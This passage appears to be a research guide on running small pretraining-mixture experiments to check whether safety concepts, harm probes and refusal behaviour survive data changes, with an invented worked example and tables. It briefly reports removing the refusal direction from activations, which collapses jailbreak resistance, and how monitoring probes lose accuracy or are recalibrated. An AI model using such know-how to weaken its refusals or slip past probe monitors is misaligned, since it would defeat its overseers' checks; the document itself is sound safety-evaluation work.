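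The model with early comments did 19 percentage points better at avoiding the risky option in moral dilemmas that differed from its training data. Late comments were at least as good for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Tice and colleagues may have found late documents so effective because their test questions were more similar to the documents. The advantage of early comments on the dilemmas was only about 4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, so a small pilot could easily miss it. The advantage also depended on post-training with answers written in the same character's voice.

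Minder and colleagues then removed the refusal direction from the models' activations. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every model, but the models with early comments still did better on the dilemmas and at following the constitution. Their values must therefore depend at least partly on something other than the refusal direction, although the experiment doesn't show what.

The models that Tice and colleagues released would allow a more direct test. Those that received synthetic documents only in midtraining started from the same pretrained checkpoint as the unfiltered model, so researchers could compare their persona directions without first mapping one model's representations onto another's. They could then steer each model along its own direction for misaligned conduct. If the directions and their effects were nearly the same but the models' choices differed, the documents would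 probably have changed which character the model associates with an AI, rather than its representation of misaligned conduct.

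## Running a mixture test and acting on the result

A developer can test how a new mixture affects safety concepts with a small experiment before paying for a full pretraining run. The steps are:

1. Write down the change, the concept at risk and the result that would stop the change.
2. Choose the arms, meaning the mixtures to compare: the old one, the new one, and a placebo that swaps in the same number of neutral tokens.
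3. Decide which quantities stay the same in every arm.
4. Train each arm from the start, or branch all the arms from a shared checkpoint.
5. Give every arm identical post-training.
6. Test every arm as a base model, after SFT and after the last stage of post-training.
7. Remove test prompts that also appear in the training data, then compare the arms.

In an invented example, a developer trains a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, of which 5% are forum posts, 10% code and 85% web pages. To improve coding, the developer wants to cut forum posts to 1% and raise code to 14%. This could weaken the model's representation of harm, because some of the forum threads explain why people won't help with something dangerous. Before the test, the developer chooses refusal erosion as the main measure and decides to accept an increase of at most 3 points.

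### Choosing the arms

| | Forum posts | Code | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old mixture | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| Placebo | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| New mixture | 1% | 14% | 85% |

The placebo replaces the forum posts with more web pages of the kind already in the mixture. Comparing it with the old mixture shows the effect of losing the forum posts, and comparing it with the new mixture shows the effect of the extra code. With only the old and new mixtures, the developer couldn't tell these effects apart.

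Ettinger and colleagues used a similar control when they chose midtraining data for Olmo 3. To test a dataset, they usually continued training a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared the result with a checkpoint trained further on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They left out the web-only control in some comparisons of many datasets, which can make a dataset's effect look larger than it is. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, safety text reduced refusal erosion by 13.8 points compared with no extra text, but ordinary web text alone accounted for 5.6 of those points.

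All three arms in the example use 100 billion tokens, because the developer replaces text instead of adding it. A developer who adds text can't hold both the total and the amount of original text constant. In the 4chan experiments, Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant so that having less of it couldn't hurt the model, and the total grew as they added 4chan text. When the total grows, another arm that adds the same amount of neutral text would separate the effect of the new text from the effect of longer training. Holding the total constant is usually more realistic, since most developers have a fixed compute budget.

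Using the same learning rate in every arm can favour one mixture. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web corpus with a version of it that had more near-duplicates removed. The original corpus produced the better 125-million-parameter model at one learning rate, but the version with fewer near-duplicates did at a slightly higher one. Repeating the comparison at a second learning rate would show whether a result depends on this choice.

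### Full runs or forks

Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on up to 25.7 billion tokens each, and each run took at most 12 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. At that speed, a run of 100 billion tokens would take at most about 750 GPU-hours, and a test with three arms and three runs per arm would take at most about 6,700 GPU-hours.

Forks take much less compute than full runs. If all the arms branch from one checkpoint at 90 billion tokens and each continues for 10 billion tokens on its own mixture, a branch takes about 75 GPU-hours. The branches also share the same axes, so the developer can use a probe trained on one branch on the others. But the checkpoint has already been trained on 4.5 billion tokens of forum posts. A fork can therefore show whether the concept fades when forum posts become rare, but not whether it would have formed with so few of them. This makes forks best for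 testing changes to midtraining, and the example needs full runs.

A fork is a clean comparison only if the developer can reproduce exactly what the model was trained on before the branch. Reflection, which makes the open-weight model Beam, fixes the order of all its pretraining data before a run begins. When new data arrives during the run, Reflection keeps the part of the order that the model has already trained on and rebuilds only the rest, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

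### How many runs each arm needs

Two models trained on the same mixture get different scores if they start from different random weights or read the text in a different order. A number called the seed controls both. The smallest difference between two arms that is statistically significant is

d = t · s · √(2/n),

where n is the number of runs per arm, s is the standard deviation between seeds, and t comes from Student's t distribution. With three runs per arm, t is 2.78 at the 5% level. If s is 1.2 points, then d = 2.78 × 1.2 × √(2/3), or about 2.7 points. Five runs per arm would lower this to about 1.8 points, and ten to 1.1.

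A true difference of 2.7 points would still reach significance only about half the time. With three runs per arm, the true difference would have to be about 3.7 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

The figure of 1.2 is invented, and the real value depends on the measure. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) found in *DataDecide* that the standard deviation between 1-billion-parameter runs could be as high as 2 points on most of their benchmarks, which would raise the threshold to 4.5. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by 0.5 points on an average of several tasks but by 1.6 on a grammar test, where the method under study seemed harmful with one seed and helpful with another.

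A developer could identify noisy measures with little compute by running the planned tests on the last few checkpoints of an existing model, then drop the tests whose results vary most. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights and ten that differed only in data order. Benchmarks that varied more between these models also varied more between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). The study covered benchmark scores, so it's uncertain whether probes behave the same way.

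Scores from a small set of prompts are also imprecise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from reinforcement learning, gives the 95% margin of error for a score near 50% on 36 questions as about 16 points either way. Peaks measured on a small set shrank by 7 to 11 points when the team tested 500 samples. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 3 points. Extra seeds don't remove this error, because every model answers the same prompts. Using the same prompts cancels part of the error when arms are compared, but an unrepresentative set can still favour one arm.

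### Post-training and test prompts

Every run in the example goes through the whole process, including post-training, with its own seed. The post-training recipe from Lu and colleagues' experiments would suit this test. It uses about 100,000 examples for SFT and 60,000 preference pairs for DPO, the same for every arm.

Testing at three stages helps locate a problem. A weak probe result in the base model suggests that pretraining didn't supply the concept. A low refusal rate after SFT suggests that refusal training didn't work as well on the new base. A difference that appears only in the final model suggests that later training is undoing the refusals. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* also tests models on harmless requests and sorts the answers into four grades: helpful, compliant but unhelpful, partly refused and fully refused. The middle two grades are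 useful because a model can become overcautious without openly refusing.

Overlap between the test prompts and the training data can be large. Lu and colleagues found that 196 of the 1,000 BeaverTails prompts also appeared in the sources of their safety text, compared with 2 of 520 in AdvBench and 3 of 200 in XSTest. In the example, overlap would probably affect the arms unequally, because the old mixture has five times as many forum posts and so is more likely to contain a prompt that someone once posted on a forum. If a prompt appears in any arm's training data, the developer should drop it from the test for every arm.

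Automatic filters miss some overlaps between training data and test items. Reflection removed a training document if it contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token sequences in a test item. "How can I kill a Python process?" has fewer than 13 tokens, so prompts like it need a separate search for exact matches. The first version of Olmo 3's filter failed to remove one benchmark because of a preprocessing mistake. Running the filter on a copy of the training data with a few known prompts added would reveal such a failure.

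### Reading the results

The table shows invented results, averaged over three runs per arm. For simplicity, suppose every measure has a standard deviation of 1.2 points between seeds. The steering test uses requests that each model refuses half the time.

| Measure | Old mixture | Placebo | New mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted harm probe, base model, accuracy | 91.0% | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Refitted harm probe, after SFT, accuracy | 93.1% | 92.7% | 92.5% |
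| Refusals after steering toward harm, after SFT | 79.0% | 78.4% | 78.1% |
| Refusal of harmful requests, after SFT | 88.0% | 87.4% | 87.1% |
| Refusal of harmful requests, after DPO | 62.0% | 57.9% | 57.0% |
| Refusal erosion | 26.0 points | 29.5 points | 30.1 points |
| Refusal of harmless requests, after DPO | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| Coding score, after DPO | 21.0% | 20.8% | 24.6% |

The new mixture improves coding by 3.6 points, as the developer hoped. But refusal erosion is 4.1 points higher than with the old mixture, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.8 points. This is good evidence of an increase, which probably exceeds the 3-point limit.

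Erosion is also 3.5 points higher with the placebo than with the old mixture, and the placebo and the new mixture differ by only 0.6 points. The loss of forum posts is therefore the likely cause, and the developer may be able to keep the extra code. Refusal of harmless requests hardly changed, so the new model hasn't become less likely to refuse requests in general.

After SFT, refusal rates in the old and new arms differ by only 0.9 points, and a developer who measured only this would have approved the change. The harm probe is 0.8 points less accurate on the new base model. That difference isn't statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 1.9, so the experiment can't rule out a real loss of accuracy. Ten runs per arm would narrow the interval to about 1.1 points on either side.

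It also matters that the developer chose refusal erosion beforehand, because even if a change affected none of eight independent measures, at least one would appear significant about a third of the time.

### Choosing a repair

| Finding | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probes can't decode the concept | Restore the lost text or replace it | Another pretraining run |
| Refitted probes work but old ones fail | Refit the probes and reset their thresholds | Labelled prompts and a little compute |
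| Probes work but steering no longer affects behaviour | Revise post-training | New examples and repeated testing |
| Behaviour matches after SFT but erodes faster later | Change the late-stage data | Scarce safety text and possibly more refusals of harmless requests |

When several of these findings occur together, the developer should restore the data before refitting any probes, because the new pretraining run will change the activations and the probes would need refitting again.

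The case for restoring text comes mainly from Li and colleagues' 4chan experiments. Those experiments added abusive text to a clean corpus, which isn't quite the same as restoring a domain after removing it. Maini and colleagues' results suggest that rewritten text can sometimes replace the original.

Refitting probes has the most direct support. In Duan's experiments, it recovered nearly all of the AUC lost to fine-tuning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) studied a different setting, where developers train a model against its own monitor, and found that whether the probe was refitted mattered more than how.

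*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* describes two ways to reset a threshold. The first uses stored harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that the desired share of them score above it. This method needs many prompts when the target false-alarm rate is low. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a threshold meant to flag 1% could flag anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%. The second uses unlabelled traffic and sets the threshold to flag the same share of requests as before the update, such as the top 1%. This method assumes that the traffic hasn't changed.

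Revising post-training has the weakest support. On one task in Laubrock's tests, post-training helped models use what they already encoded, but on another it did not. No one appears to have shown that extra post-training reconnects refusal to a concept of harm after the mixture changes. A developer who tries this should repeat both the steering test and the refusal tests, because a model can learn to refuse familiar requests without using the concept.

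In the example, the fix is to change the late-stage data. Lu and colleagues' results support this, although their safety text also slightly lowered general ability. Forum posts may protect refusal less well than that text did, because only some of them discuss harm. To test this, the developer could branch the three new-mixture runs at 90 billion tokens and finish them on text that is 10% forum posts. This would raise the forum's overall share from 1% to 1.9% and take at most about 225 GPU-hours before post-training. If erosion returned to about 26 points and coding stayed near 24.6%, the developer could keep most of the mixture change.

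### How well small runs predict large ones

Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 corpora to measure how often the corpus that is better for a small model is also better for a larger one. When they compared pairs of corpora, the results at 150 million parameters matched those at 1 billion about 80% of the time. None of eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes predicted better for the same compute. Reliability varied greatly by test: very small models gave good predictions for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, but predictions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, were hardly better than chance until the small models were close to full size.

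Chen and colleagues, who developed the method behind the Olmo 3 mixture, found that mixtures ranked in much the same order when tested on models with at least 15 million parameters as on 1-billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation above 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.73 with 1-million-parameter models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) reports that the losses of 57-million-parameter and 760-million-parameter models were also highly correlated, though the strength of the correlation depended on the test text. *MergeMix* (2026) found that a midtraining mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model still worked well at 16 billion.

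These studies all measured loss or general ability, so they don't show that a small model can predict what happens to a safety concept. They do suggest how to choose and score tests. Heineman and colleagues divided the largest gap between any two models' scores on a benchmark by the variation between one model's last checkpoints. This signal-to-noise ratio explained 63% of the variation in how reliably small-model results identified the right corpus. A developer could calculate the same ratio for a harm probe or a set of refusal prompts. Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions from small models on some benchmarks when they used the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. For refusal, the equivalent would be the probability that a reply begins with a refusal.

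Small tests can also mislead because a scarce source repeats more often in a long run than in a short test. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed a small collection of Wikipedia articles with web text and predicted the best shares from a run one-sixteenth as long. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the predicted share of web text was off by 85 percentage points. Shrinking the sources to one-sixteenth of their size, so that the articles repeated as often as in the full run, reduced the error to 10 points. For a 30-million-parameter model, however, the same correction increased the error from 25 points to 55.

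Suppose the full run in the example will use 1 trillion tokens, 1% of them from a pool of 5 billion tokens of forum posts. The model will then read each post about twice. The test run uses only 1 billion tokens of forum posts, so it needn't repeat any. To match the full run's repetition, the developer should cut the test's pool to 500 million tokens.

Even then, the test model will have far fewer exposures to a rare concept. If a concept appears once in every 20 million forum tokens, the full run contains 500 exposures at the 1% share, and the test run only 50. A concept that fails to form in the test might therefore still form in the full model. If the test model is too small to learn the concept from either mixture, the two mixtures will look alike in the test even though the full models could differ. The developer should therefore check that probes on the old-mixture models do clearly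 better than chance on a difficult test set.

The best mixture can also change with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models did best with more factual text and less mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues made rankings from small models more reliable by training those models at a very low learning rate. This raised the rank correlation between 125-million-parameter models and carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter ones above 0.95 across 23 datasets. But the method ranks datasets by loss, and a model trained at such a low rate may not learn a usable concept of harm. Running the test at two sizes is probably more informative, because it shows whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, for example, early persona comments had a much greater benefit in the larger model.

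### Public models that could save the pretraining

Researchers could do much of this work on existing models. The *DataDecide* collection has 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints. It includes 1-billion-parameter models trained on Dolma 1.7, a public corpus, with and without its Reddit posts. Each version has three complete runs, all on the same number of tokens, so other sources replaced the Reddit posts. The two versions are therefore close to the old mixture and the placebo in the example, except that the cut removes Reddit completely. A researcher could fit harm probes to all six models, give them identical post-training and measure refusal erosion. The collection also has versions trained without code.

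Researchers could run a harm probe on the 20 models of 1 billion parameters that Heineman and colleagues released, and use the measured standard deviation in place of the invented 1.2 points. *PolyPythias* (2025) has ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which could also show how the noise changes with model size. Neither collection can show the effect of changing the mixture, because the runs within each collection use the same data.

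### What developers report

Ettinger and colleagues ran five rounds of full midtraining on candidate mixtures for Olmo 3 and tested each resulting model before and after SFT. Between the first and fifth rounds, the average score rose from 49.7 to 53.1 for the base models and from 35.2 to 37.3 after SFT. Their account of how they chose the mixture appears to cover only general abilities. Adding a harm probe and a refusal test would have taken little extra work, because they already had models from several mixtures at both stages.

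Reflection also tested new midtraining sources on smaller models. Each test mixture was half the mixture from its previous large run and half the new source. The company looked at training stability and performance on later tasks. It reports safety separately, for the finished model, which refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Its pretraining filters removed sexual content and personal data, and it plans to target individual harms in future. That would change how much text about harm the model reads, so comparing harm probes before and after the change would be especially useful.

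Neither report appears to compare safety representations between mixtures. Two reports can't establish what other developers do, and companies may run such tests without publishing them.
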